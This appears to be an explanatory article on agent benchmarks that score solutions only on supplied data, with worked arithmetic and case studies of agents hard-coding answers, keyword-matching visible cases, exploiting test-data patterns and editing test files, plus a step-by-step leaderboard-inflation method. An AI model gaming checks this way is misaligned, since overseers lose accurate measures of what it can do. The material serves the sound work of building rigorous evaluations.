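# Agent benchmarks that check solutions only on the supplied data: how fitting the examples inflates reported success

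## What it means to check an agent only on the data it was given

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, running commands and editing files. Developers and researchers compare agents with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that a computer can score. In a typical task, the agent might repair a program or analyse a batch of measurements. When the agent has finished, a separate program called the verifier tests the result and computes a score.

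The agent usually gets some data to work with, such as example inputs, recordings or a few tests. Some verifiers run a visible-only check, which scores the solution on that data alone. A solution can pass this check by fitting the supplied data and still fail on other inputs that the task description covers. Whether that is a defect in the benchmark depends on what the task asked for.

### How an evaluation runs

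Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the common terms. A task is a single problem with defined inputs and success criteria, a trial is one attempt at it, and a grader (or verifier) scores the attempt. The model works through a harness, software that carries out the model's commands and returns the results, so a score always measures the model and harness together.

A task is stored as a folder. Harbor's *Overview*, which documents a widely used task format, lists an instruction, an environment and a test script. The environment is usually a container, an isolated software installation with the task's files already in it. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes the same layout for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, plus an oracle solution that demonstrates a valid approach. In a trial, the framework starts the environment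 and the agent works there until it submits or runs out of time. Then the test script runs and writes a number to a file. The benchmark's headline figure is the average of these numbers over many tasks, often with several trials of each.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested agents on programming puzzles in a directory of four files: the problem statement, a solution template, a file of test cases, and a script that runs the solution on those cases. The agent could open, edit and run all four. The test cases in the directory are provided cases, meaning inputs, examples or tests that the agent can see and try its solution on while it works. Before each trial, the researchers removed a random 30% of the puzzle's original tests, up to ten, without telling the agent. These are hidden cases, which the agent never sees and which are used only to score the finished submission.

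Hidden cases are useful only if the submission stops changing before they run. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 26 long engineering tasks, freezes the files that the task names as its deliverable and evaluates them on an isolated verifier with no network connection. Packages that the agent installed do not carry over. Without the freeze, an agent that learned its score on the hidden cases could adjust its solution in response, and the hidden cases would then work like provided ones.

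A benchmark can hide its test script and still check an agent only on the data it was given. In *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, Bercovich (2026), a reviewer for Terminal-Bench, explains that the contents of the tests folder enter the container only just before the tests run. The agent therefore cannot read the script, but the script may run the submission only on files that were in the workspace all along. The check is then still visible-only, because the agent had access to every input even though the expected answers were hidden.

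A benchmark that scores both kinds of case can report the difference. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, a set of 30 programming tasks, write it as

Δ(c) = s_val(c) − s_test(c)

where c is the submitted code, s_val is the share of visible tests it passes and s_test is the share of hidden tests it passes. They call Δ the reward hacking gap. Cole and colleagues call their version, which applies one scoring rule to both sets of cases, the deployment gap. "Visible–hidden gap" is a more neutral name for the same subtraction.

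The gap measures different things depending on how closely the hidden cases follow the task description. Zhao and colleagues keep their hidden cases close to the description. In their database task, the visible tests exercise joining, grouping and filtering one at a time, while the hidden tests combine them in a single query, which the written specification requires. In OWE-Bench, some hidden cases resemble the provided ones and others differ in kind (distribution shift). In one task, for instance, the agent must find a way to extract features from vibration recordings that will work on machines it has no data from. A gap on that task may come from careless fitting or from the difficulty of carrying a method over to a new machine.

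### An answer about these files, or a method for other files

Bercovich notes that task writers disagree about whether the agent should hand over the answer or "a piece of software that gives you the answer", and prefers software because it is easier to test. A verifier can run a program again on new inputs, but if it runs the program only on the supplied files, the test is no broader than checking a list of answers. Elsewhere in the guide, Bercovich advises testing examples beyond those available to the agent.

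Some tasks concern only the supplied file, so checking the agent's work on that file is enough. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* reproduces the instruction for one such task, in which the agent receives one output file from a Raman setup, an instrument that measures how a material scatters laser light. The sample is graphene, and the agent must fit two named peaks in the spectrum and write four values for each to a results file. A test can determine whether the submission is correct by comparing these eight numbers with trustworthy reference values. The task does not require the agent's fitting code to work on any other spectrum.

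Checking an agent only on the data it was given requires the evaluator to keep the reference values out of the agent's reach. In an answer task, the agent must see the input but not the reference answer, which, as Bercovich points out, it could otherwise copy.

Other tasks, such as the vibration task, ask for something that must work beyond the supplied data. Another task in OWE-Bench asks the agent to improve a procedure for sizing the structure of concrete buildings, and the verifier applies the procedure to ten buildings that the agent has not seen, between 6 and 20 storeys high. If Cole and colleagues had scored the procedure only on buildings in the workspace, a perfect score would have shown that it can size those buildings. It might also work for concrete buildings in general, but the check would have provided no evidence of that.

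Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, say that an evaluation has outcome validity when a positive result from the verifier means that the agent completed the task. Their example of a failure is a false positive in which a wrong software patch passes an incomplete set of tests. A check that uses only the supplied data can have outcome validity for the task "report the peaks in this file" but lack it for "write a program that finds peaks".

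Current benchmarks mix the two sorts of deliverable. Terminal-Bench 3.0 (2026) lists scientific analyses, quantitative computations and business decisions among the files its agents hand in, along with source code and trained models. Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (2026), its sister benchmark for research work, includes sensor calibration and model fitting, and either label could cover a set of constants for one recorded dataset or a procedure for future ones. The difference is clear only from the instruction, which may or may not cover inputs or conditions outside the workspace. The file format is a poor guide. The aircraft task in OWE-Bench requires a single design, which looks like an answer, but the aircraft has to complete 34 simulated flights in conditions the agent has not seen.

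A benchmark may keep some tasks private so that developers cannot train on them, but still check solutions to those tasks only on the data the agent was given. Zhao and colleagues warn against confusing private tasks with hidden tests. Their visible and hidden suites both test the same piece of software, whereas the splits in some other benchmarks separate one task from another.

### An invented example: forty instrument files

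The following example and its numbers are invented. A laboratory gives an agent 40 files from one instrument. Each file holds a noisy curve with a few peaks and comes with an expert's list of where the peaks are. The laboratory asks the agent for a script that finds the peaks in files from this instrument. The verifier runs the script on the same 40 files and counts a file as correct if the script reports every peak on the expert's list and no others.

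Suppose three agents submit three different scripts.

- The general method estimates the noise in each file from its flat stretches, subtracts the slowly drifting background, and keeps any bump that stands well clear of the noise and has a plausible width.
- The tuned script uses one fixed height threshold, one minimum distance between peaks and one smoothing setting. The agent tried several hundred combinations and kept the one that got all 40 files right.
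- The lookup table contains the 40 file names with the expert's peaks typed in next to them. For any other file name it returns an empty list.

All three scripts score 100%. The laboratory then records 40 new files on the same instrument, has the expert mark them, and runs the unchanged scripts again. Later it does the same with 40 files from a second instrument that has a noisier detector.

| Script | 40 supplied files | 40 new files, same instrument | Visible–hidden gap | 40 files, noisier instrument |
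|---|---|---|---|---|
| General method | 100% | 95% | 5 points | 75% |
| Tuned script | 100% | 65% | 35 points | 25% |
| Lookup table | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 0% |

The visible-only check cannot rank these scripts, so a laboratory that chose among them by that score would be choosing at random, with a one in three chance of installing a program that does nothing. Even the general method scores slightly lower on new files from the same instrument, because scores on the cases used to develop a method tend to be inflated for statistical reasons.

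In the last column, the general method drops to 75% on the noisier instrument. This isn't evidence that the agent did the job badly, because the instruction covered only files from "this instrument". The drop would count against the agent if the instruction had asked for a script for instruments of this type.

If the task were instead to list the peaks in these 40 files, and the expert's lists were moved out of the workspace, a correct table of 40 answers would be exactly what the laboratory requested, and a score of 100% would show that the agent had completed the task.

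### Overfitting, hard-coding, tampering and training contamination

Overfitting is fitting a solution to features of the provided cases that do not hold for the task in general. An honest engineer could produce the tuned script and believe in it. Gabor and colleagues describe a related problem in programming puzzles, which they call a heuristic solution. The code solves small inputs by brute force and returns a fixed value for large ones, such as 0, because 0 is usually right.

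Hard-coding is writing the answers to particular provided cases into the solution instead of computing them. The purest example is a lookup table. Gabor and colleagues also count a program that reads the expected output from the visible test file at run time. The line between hard-coding and overfitting is blurry in practice, because adding a special threshold just to make one provided file pass is nearly the same as writing in that file's answer.

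Researchers disagree about how much of this to call "reward hacking", the usual term for raising a score in a way that defeats its purpose. Zhao and colleagues apply the term to any positive gap. Gabor and colleagues reserve it for hard-coding and interfering with the tests, and put heuristic solutions in a milder category. The narrower usage seems safer, since Gabor and colleagues also found legitimate attempts that passed every visible test but failed a hidden one because the code was slow or missed an edge case. A gap shows that a solution does less than its visible score suggests, but it doesn't show why.

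Tampering, in which the agent changes the verifier or reads its hidden answers, is a different fault. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, searched its own evaluation records for tampering and found five models editing the test files on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The edits had no effect because the scoring system restores those files before grading. Terminal-Bench 3.0 goes further and moves the agent's finished files to a separate container for scoring. Both defences isolate the verifier from the agent, but even perfect isolation would not catch the lookup table, which would still score 100% on the 40 supplied files.

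An agent can also tamper with the tests without overfitting. In one EvilGenie trial, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro altered the test script, but the program it submitted was also correct under the original script.

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman's overview of CAISI's search, divides cheating differently, into solution contamination, where the agent obtains information that gives the solution away, and grader gaming, where it exploits a weakness in the scoring. Grader gaming includes both hard-coding and crashing a server with a flood of data when the task was to exploit a specific security flaw in it. That category is too broad for a discussion of visible-only checks, because fresh inputs would expose the hard-coded values but not the server crash.

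Benchmark data can also reach a model before the evaluation, through its training data. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every frontier model the company tested could reproduce, for certain tasks, either the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem statement. CAISI distinguishes this from an agent looking up a solution during the trial. It also differs from overfitting, because a fix recalled from training may be entirely correct and so pass any number of hidden cases. Passing would not show that the model could have found the fix without having seen it. Testing that requires tasks that were not in the model's training data, because a correct recalled fix would also work on new inputs for an old task.

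## Why a score on visible cases overstates success

The lookup table and the general method in the instrument example both scored 100% on the 40 supplied files, because many different programs can produce the same outputs on any limited set of examples. How much the visible score overstates success depends on how the agent arrived at its program, especially how many attempts it made and how much it learned about the supplied cases.

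### Many programs fit the same examples

Suppose a program must answer yes or no for each of 20 possible inputs, and the agent sees the correct answers for ten of them. There are 2^20 (about a million) ways to fill in all 20 answers, and exactly 1,024 of them match the ten visible answers. Those 1,024 include every combination of answers to the other ten inputs, so only one is correct on all 20. All 1,024 have a perfect visible score, but their average accuracy on the unseen inputs is 50%, the same as expected from random guessing.

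An agent reads the task description and writes a program that would make sense to a programmer, so its passing program is much more likely to be right than one picked at random from that list. In practice, how much the score overstates success depends on which wrong programs the agent tends to write and whether any of the provided cases expose them.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) collects wrong programs that passed the tests of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises. One exercise was to return the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also cut each one down to a whole number, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Another exercise was to sort number words, and the program dropped any word that appeared twice. A third was to find the difference between the first even and the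 first odd number in a list, and the program always returned it without a minus sign. These programs contain ordinary mistakes that the tests didn't cover, and none of them is a lookup table.

### What the gap is made of

The visible–hidden gap is V − H, where V is a submission's visible score and H its hidden score. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split a difference of this sort into three parts. Write V∞ for the score the submission would get on an unlimited supply of cases like the provided ones, and H∞ for its score on an unlimited supply of cases like the hidden ones. Then

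V − H = (V − V∞) + (V∞ − H∞) + (H∞ − H)

The adaptivity gap, V − V∞, is the amount by which fitting these particular provided cases raised the score. The distribution gap, V∞ − H∞, is positive when the hidden cases are harder or differ in kind. The remaining term, H∞ − H, is due to luck in which hidden cases the evaluator drew. Only the adaptivity gap reflects overfitting, but subtracting H from V gives the sum of all three.

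Luck can change a score a lot when there are few hidden cases. Recht and colleagues tested image classifiers on 10,000 new images, enough to measure accuracy to within about one percentage point. With 40 files, a score of 65% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 50% to 78%. In the instrument example, the general method's 5-point gap (two files out of 40) could easily be chance, but chance in the new files can't explain the tuned script's 35-point gap.

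An evaluator can remove the distribution gap by setting hidden cases aside at random before the agent starts, as Gabor and colleagues did with their programming puzzles. V∞ and H∞ are then equal, and any remaining gap comes from adaptation and luck.

### The arithmetic of selection

Selecting an agent's attempts by whether they pass the provided cases inflates its visible score, even if the agent never looks at those cases. In an invented example, 10% of an agent's attempts are right. Right attempts always pass, and a wrong attempt passes each provided case with probability 0.5, independently of the other cases.

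With two provided cases, a wrong attempt passes both with probability 0.25. The share of all attempts that pass is therefore 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.25 = 32.5%, and the share of passing attempts that are right is 0.10 / 0.325, or 31%. In general, if p is the share of right attempts, q the chance that a wrong one passes a case, and n the number of cases, then

share of passing attempts that are right = p / (p + (1 − p)qⁿ)

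Suppose the agent can now make up to eight attempts at each task and submits the first that passes the visible cases. All eight fail with probability 0.675⁸, about 4%, so the benchmark reports success on about 96% of tasks. Only 31% of the accepted submissions are right, so true success is about 29%. Compared with a single attempt, which is right 10% of the time, retrying raises true success by 19 points but reported success by 63.

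With ten provided cases, fewer than one in a thousand wrong attempts passes them all. About 99% of passing attempts are right, and after eight attempts reported and true success are both about 57%. Reported success has fallen by almost 40 points and true success has nearly doubled, because the agent now discards wrong attempts it would previously have submitted.

Ten cases work this well only if they are independent, and real test cases often aren't. A program that mishandles empty lists will pass any number of tests that contain no empty list. Suppose a tenth of the wrong attempts have a flaw that none of the provided cases test, and so pass every case, while the other wrong attempts pass each case with probability 4/9. This keeps the average pass probability at 0.5.

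| Provided cases | Wrong attempts | Passing attempts that are right | Reported success, eight attempts | True success, eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | All independent | 31% | 96% | 29% |
| 10 | All independent | 99% | 57% | 57% |
| 2 | A tenth pass every case | 29% | 97% | 28% |
| 10 | A tenth pass every case | 53% | 82% | 43% |

The correlation hardly matters with two cases, but with ten it brings back a gap of almost 40 points. More cases of the same kind won't close that gap, because at most 53% of passing attempts can be right. The evaluator would need a new kind of case that exposes the shared flaw.

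Attempts can also be correlated with each other. An agent that misreads the task may misread it the same way all eight times, and retries then raise the visible score less than independent attempts would. If all eight attempts are identical, reported success stays at 32.5% and true success at 10%.

Selection can also rank agents in the wrong order. Suppose a stronger agent is right on 60% of tasks and makes one attempt at each. With two independent cases, its reported score is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 70%. The weaker agent's reported score with eight attempts is 96%, although it solves about half as many tasks.

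### Resampling with real models

Stroebl and colleagues measured this effect on real models. They drew at least 200 programs per exercise from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, and accepted or rejected each program using the original tests, which served as the provided cases. They then ran the accepted programs on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests to the same exercises. These added tests served as the hidden cases.

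Weaker models produced false positives (wrong programs that the tests accepted) at higher rates than stronger ones, and the relationship was close to a straight line across several model families. This limits what retries can achieve, because unlimited attempts guarantee that some program eventually passes but don't change the chance that a passing program is right. In the two-case example above, that chance is 31%, so the weaker agent could never reach the stronger agent's 60% by retrying. Stroebl and colleagues found real pairs like this, in which a weaker model with unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. Much of the effect came from exercises with poor tests, but these were common. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval exercises they analysed, fewer than 90% of accepted programs were right.

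They also point out that they would have missed the gap if they had used the original tests both to select programs and to score them. Anyone reading a score from a check on only the visible cases would miss such a gap for the same reason.

False positives become more common in later attempts, even though each new program is an independent draw, because the easy exercises usually pass early and the ones left are mostly hard. Stroebl and colleagues show this with a simple model whose values come from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+. Llama gets 87% of its programs right on easy exercises, which make up 58% of the set, and 13% right on the hard ones that make up the rest. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. A program that passes on the first attempt is then correct 84% of the time, compared with 58% on the second attempt. On the third attempt the figure is 42%,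 and from then on an accepted program is more likely to be wrong than right.

Whether more attempts are worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong program does. Stroebl and colleagues found that if a false positive does four times as much harm as a right program does good, the best limit is five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even with free computing. If a false positive does no harm, more attempts can only help. The false-positive rate rose much more slowly for some models than for others, and the researchers could not find an intuitive reason.

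These results come from short exercises and old models, and each program was sampled independently, with no feedback from the tests. The specific rates won't carry over to current agents, but the ceiling will, because it follows from any check that accepts some wrong solutions. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reproduced the link between accuracy and false positives on both sets of exercises and on CodeContests, a collection of competition problems, and refined it for verifiers that give a graded score instead of a pass or fail.

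### Repeated feedback from one dataset

An agent usually runs its program on the provided cases, sees what failed and writes the next version in response. Statisticians call this adaptive use of the data, and it breaks the usual guarantees about how far a measured score can be from the true one.

For programs that someone wrote down before seeing the data, the guarantee is generous. If k programs run on n cases drawn at random, the chance that any of the k scores is off by more than ε is at most

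2k · e^(−2ε²n)

This formula requires about 740 cases for 95% confidence that one program's score is within 5 points of the truth, and about 2,120 for the same confidence about a thousand programs at once. The number of cases less than triples because it grows only with the logarithm of the number of programs.

When the agent gets feedback, the guarantee has to cover every program it might have written, not just those that ran, because each program depends on earlier scores. If each score tells the agent only "better" or "worse", a thousand rounds can branch into 2^1000 possible programs, and the same formula now requires about 139,000 cases. This is a worst-case figure, and most agents would do far less damage, though a single round of adaptation can be enough to cause harm. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) shows that if the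 evaluator simply reports exact averages, the data needed can grow in proportion to the number of adaptive questions.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives a method for inflating a score in one round of a contest where contestants must guess yes-or-no labels that the organiser has withheld.

1. Submit many lists of random guesses.
2. Keep the lists that scored at least 50%.
3. For each label, take a majority vote among the lists kept, and submit the result.

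Each kept list agrees with the true labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The contestant has learned nothing, so the final list would still match any other labels only about half the time. With k random lists and n labels, the false advantage grows like √(k/n), which makes small datasets easier to exploit. On 40 labels, 200 random lists are enough for a final score of about 90%.

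Scores can also be inflated without an attacker. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst following a common routine. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records (data set aside for testing), each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. The analyst picked attributes that correlated with the label in the training set, checked that the correlation also appeared in the holdout, and combined the best 500 into a classifier. Because the labels were random, no classifier could predict new ones with better than 50% accuracy, yet this one scored over 63% on both sets. The analyst had used the holdout to choose the attributes, so it was no longer a fair test of the classifier.

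Their remedy, the reusable holdout, limits what the analyst can learn about the holdout data. The analyst works freely on the training data but can consult the holdout only through a program called Thresholdout. If a classifier scores about the same on both sets, Thresholdout returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If the scores differ, it returns the holdout score with random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy answers, it stops responding. The number of holdout cases needed grows with the logarithm of the number of questions, multiplied by roughly the square root of the number of times the analyst overfits. In the simulation, Thresholdout removed the false 63%, although with weaker settings than the proof requires.

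Blum and Hardt's Ladder does something similar for contest leaderboards. It releases a new score only when a submission beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With k submissions scored on n cases, the error in the best score is at most proportional to the cube root of log(kn)/n, whereas on an ordinary leaderboard it can grow like √(k/n). Going from 10 submissions to 1,000 on 4,000 cases multiplies √(k/n) by 10 and the Ladder's bound by about 1.13.

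The Ladder has limits that matter for agent tasks. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness that leads to severe overfitting on small datasets. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds. A developer who runs many copies of an agent and pools what they learn may face a similar problem.

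Neither remedy works when the check uses only visible data, because both control what the analyst learns from data they can't see, and here the agent already has the data. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it.

### Contests and image benchmarks where rankings survived

Overfitting to a reused test set is possible in theory, but in machine learning it has happened less than many researchers expected. Dwork and colleagues had cited Kaggle, a platform for prediction contests, as clear evidence of it. Blum and Hardt then examined 1,785 submissions to one Kaggle contest and found little overfitting.

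*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared scores on two parts of the test set in 120 Kaggle contests. Kaggle publishes the test examples without their answers and secretly divides them into a public and a private part. Scores on the public part appear on a leaderboard during the contest, and scores on the private part decide the winner. If contestants had overfitted to the leaderboard, their public scores would be well above their private ones. Among the best submissions, the gap was typically under one percentage point of accuracy, even though some contests had received tens of thousands of submissions. Most of the exceptions had very small test sets (one had only 400 public and 100 private examples) or a division that wasn't random.

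Individual contestants can still do worse than the average. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a particle-physics contest with nearly 2,000 participants. One team tuned its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score and led the public leaderboard, but finished eighth.

Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that researchers had used for about a decade, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models barely changed. Each point of improvement on the old test came with 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. The newest models' accuracy fell the least, whereas it should have fallen the most if years of tuning had inflated the scores.

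Recht and colleagues think the drop came mainly from the distribution gap. When they chose new ImageNet images that more human labellers had agreed on, average accuracy rose from 12 points below the original score to 2 points above it. A 10-point gap between visible and hidden cases can therefore come entirely from how the evaluator picks the hidden cases. Recht and colleagues could not rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's score by the same amount, which would not change the ranking.

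These studies are good evidence that reusing a test set is often harmless, but their findings depend on conditions that don't hold when an agent has the provided answers in its workspace.

Kaggle contestants got one overall score per submission and never saw the answers to the test examples. An agent with the expected outputs can see which case failed and by how much, and it can check again as often as its time allows. The image researchers could tune their models against the test images but trained them on other images. A visible-only check scores the solution on the same data the agent has for building it.

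Agents also have a wider range of possible solutions than image classifiers do. Recht and colleagues suggest that standard training methods produce classifiers too similar to one another for much adaptive overfitting to occur, whereas an agent can write any program, including a lookup table. The classifiers' test sets were also much larger than the few dozen examples an agent task may supply. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting.

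Incentives probably matter too. A Kaggle contestant who overfits to the public leaderboard risks losing the prize, because the private score decides who wins. A benchmark that checks solutions only on visible cases has no private score, so nothing penalises an overfitted solution.

The stable rankings on ImageNet give little reason to trust a ranking of agents. The ImageNet models were trained in similar ways and lost similar amounts of accuracy on the new images, whereas agents may differ widely in how many attempts they make and in whether they write answers into their code. The gaps measured for agents have also been larger than those on Kaggle. Cole and colleagues report an average of 18 points, although part of that may be distribution gap.

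## Individual solutions that fitted the supplied files

Several research teams have read the code of agent-built programs that passed the checks on the supplied cases without performing the intended task. The programs did this in four ways, some of which are easier to expose with new test cases than others.

| Mechanism | What the program relies on | Example | Do new cases of the same kind expose it? |
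|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | Recorded outputs for the provided inputs | C compiler | Yes |
| Keyword special-casing | Words that identify a provided case, and code written for that case | Database-analytics agent | Yes, unless they repeat an old request |
| Regularities in the test data | A pattern that all the test inputs share and real inputs lack | Key-value store, GPU kernels | No |
| Over-specialisation | Real work on the task, tuned to the provided cases | MicroPython interpreter | Partly, through a lower score |

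### A compiler that looked up its answers

SpecBench contains a close counterpart to the lookup table in the invented instrument example. One of its tasks is to build a C compiler, a program that translates code written in the programming language C into processor instructions. The agent starts with a written specification, unfinished starter code and a visible set of test programs.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex submitted a compiler that cannot translate any program. While building it, Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, a C compiler already installed on the machine, and saved their output in a 2,900-line table, indexed by a hash (a short fingerprint) of each program's source code. Given a program, the submission computes its hash, looks up the saved output and produces instructions that print it. Zhao and colleagues report that the submission passed 97% of the visible tests and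 none of the hidden ones.

Codex needed only the test programs, because it got the expected outputs from GCC. The same method would have worked on a benchmark that showed the programs but hid those outputs.

Codex was working inside AIDE, a search program that keeps many candidate versions and builds on the one with the highest score on the visible tests. Earlier in the search, Codex had written a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE discarded it in favour of the lookup table, which scored 44 points higher on the visible tests and 43 points lower on the hidden ones.

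### An analytics agent that recognised two requests

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents. One task called for an agent that analyses databases on request. The builder received a written requirement and two example requests, and could submit up to ten versions for scoring on those two. The researchers then ran the frozen submission on six hidden requests.

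Qwen3.6, an open-weight model, delivered a 2,073-line Python script. The script never calls a language model, although the task supplied one for the finished agent to use. Instead, it searches each request for phrases from the two examples. Phrases such as "recognized net sales" mark a request as the commerce example, and phrases such as "adoption" mark it as the other. The script then runs database queries written for the matching example, with details such as the start and end of the quarter hard-coded.

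Over ten rounds, the average score on the two examples rose from 38 to 99, then finished at 96. The hidden requests were for other analyses of other databases, and none of the six runs produced a valid result. Five stopped after a hundredth of a second with the message "Unknown case type: None". The sixth stopped because the database had no table called "organizations". That request had probably contained one of the adoption phrases, which would have caused the old queries to run on a new database.

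During development, a language model scored each version against a list of requirements. Its last round of feedback noted that the dashboard switched between two fixed panels instead of calculating their contents, but it still gave that example 92 out of 100. The model's task was to grade the output for a single request, which a hard-coded answer can get right.

Hard-coding only partly explains the low hidden score, because the task was difficult for all the models. The best of the five models in the main comparison averaged 14 out of 100 on the same six requests.

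Keyword rules can also damage an agent that already works. In another AgentSWE task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to improve an existing agent on PinchBench, a benchmark whose tasks include meeting summaries and spreadsheets. The model wrote separate instructions for each category of task it could see, and a keyword rule to choose between them. The agent's score rose by 59 points on the visible tasks but fell from 61 to 46 on the hidden ones. Of the 40 hidden tasks, 20 went worse and six went better, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

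### A store that recomputed the test values

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, told the AI Conference about an agent that made a key-value store roughly six times faster by having it stop saving the values, as Lorica (2026) reports in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*. A key-value store is a simple database that saves a value under a key and returns it on request.

In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) describe Jitskit, a pipeline that uses several agents to design, write and test a key-value store for a particular workload. The goal is to handle as many operations per second as possible. They chose key-value stores partly because correctness looked easy to check: a read must return exactly the bytes last written under that key. They expected this to leave little room for fake speed-ups.

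The test traffic came from YCSB, a standard database benchmark that computes each value from the key and a small starting number called a seed. After about 12 rounds without progress, the store's speed jumped sixfold. A reviewer read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that handles reads. The store was keeping a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputing the value on each read, and it passed because the recomputed bytes were correct.

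The gain came from needing less memory. The team's usual YCSB workload has 250 million values of 100 bytes each, about 25 GB in total. Some of its tests allow the store only 8 GB of memory, so an ordinary store must keep fetching values from disk. Seeds for all those keys take up 4 GB and fit in memory. The trick fails on a real user's data, because no formula can generate values such as a customer's address from their keys.

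In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure to a specification that did not require the store to keep whatever values a client supplies and, separately, to a test that used predictable values. In their view, fixing one fault would not fix the other. The first diagnosis is debatable, because the sample specification that Liu and colleagues print already requires a read to return the last value written. The recomputing store would break that rule for any value that YCSB had not generated. On that reading, the specification was adequate and the test data was the main problem.

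Another Jitskit store relied on a pattern in the keys. A store normally uses a hash function to spread arbitrary keys across its memory slots. In a recording of traffic from one of Meta's caching systems, the keys were whole numbers with hardly any gaps, so the agent skipped the hash function and used the key itself to pick the slot. With text keys or widely spaced numbers, different keys would land in the same slot and the store would silently return wrong data. An auditing agent in the pipeline caught the shortcut by rerunning the tests with the keys randomly relabelled. Restoring a real hash function reduced the store's speed by 17%.

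Liu and colleagues add that the shortcut would be legitimate if the user had said that keys would always be closely packed whole numbers.

More test data from the same source would not have exposed either store, because the recomputing store can handle any new YCSB values and the store without a hash function can handle any recording with closely packed keys. Holding out a random part of this data is enough to catch a lookup table, but it would have left the visible–hidden gap close to zero for both stores.

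### GPU tasks where a constant is the right answer

Some tasks in KernelBench have a simpler version of the same weakness. In this benchmark, a model must write a GPU kernel (a small program for a graphics processor) that computes a given function correctly and quickly. The verifier compares the kernel's output with a reference on random inputs. Zhu and colleagues found that the output of some functions, such as relu(x − 2) and mean(softmax(x)), changes little or not at all with those inputs.

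The function relu(x − 2) subtracts 2 from each number and replaces negative results with 0. If every random input lies between 0 and 1, the right answer is always 0, and a kernel that returns 0 without reading its input passes. It would be wrong for an input of 5, where the right answer is 3.

The other example has a different problem, which is that the task doesn't test whether the model can write a softmax kernel. Softmax turns a list of n numbers into n positive numbers that add up to 1, so their mean is always 1/n. A kernel that always returns 1/n is mathematically correct for every list of that length, so testing it on hidden inputs of the same length would find no error.

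*Robust-kbench*, a stricter benchmark built from KernelBench, leaves out such tasks. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) describes its filter, which removes tasks whose output varies by less than 0.01 across random inputs and tasks whose output is nearly uniform.

Adding more varied inputs helps with functions like relu(x − 2), but how much depends on which inputs the evaluator chooses. *Measuring the Checker* (2026) compares checks by the share of deliberately broken kernels they catch. One hardened version of the KernelBench check caught 8.5 percentage points more than the official version. Less than half of that gain came from its four new input sets, which were rescaled copies of the originals. The rest came from a tighter limit on numerical error.

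This evidence is about what the tasks allow, not how many agents would notice that a constant passes or would submit one if they noticed.

### Faster practice programs and a database in pieces

MicroPython is a compact version of Python for small devices. In one OWE-Bench task, agents have 16 hours to make its interpreter (the program that runs Python code) use fewer processor instructions. They can measure their progress on practice programs, but the verifier measures the finished interpreter on hidden programs, which must still produce exactly the right output.

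Cole and colleagues examined eight attempts by OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Its main failure was building shortcuts that sped up individual practice programs instead of improving the core interpreter. It also judged speed only on the practice programs, so its measurements could not distinguish a shortcut for one program from an improvement that would help them all.

Like the tuned script in the instrument example, such shortcuts can be made in good faith. Finding the slowest practice program and speeding it up is a normal way to begin, and it works if most programs share the slow part. The mistake is to continue without testing on a program from outside the practice set.

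The fourteen models in OWE-Bench averaged about 47 on this task's practice programs and 22 on the hidden ones. Both sets contained similar kinds of programs, so a deliberate distribution shift doesn't explain the gap. Some of the gap may come from interpreters that gave wrong output on a hidden program, rather than from lost speed. The practice score was also a poor guide to which attempt to keep. Choosing the best of eight attempts by that score gained only 2 points over choosing at random, a difference that could be chance.

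An SQL database from SpecBench is a clearer example of over-specialisation without any trick. The agent wrote separate code for each feature in the visible tests. Each piece worked alone, but the pieces did not share information about the tables. When a query joined employees to departments and then grouped the result by a department column, the grouping code could not find the column that the join had added. The database passed all of the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones.

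### How often this happens, and whether agents mean to do it

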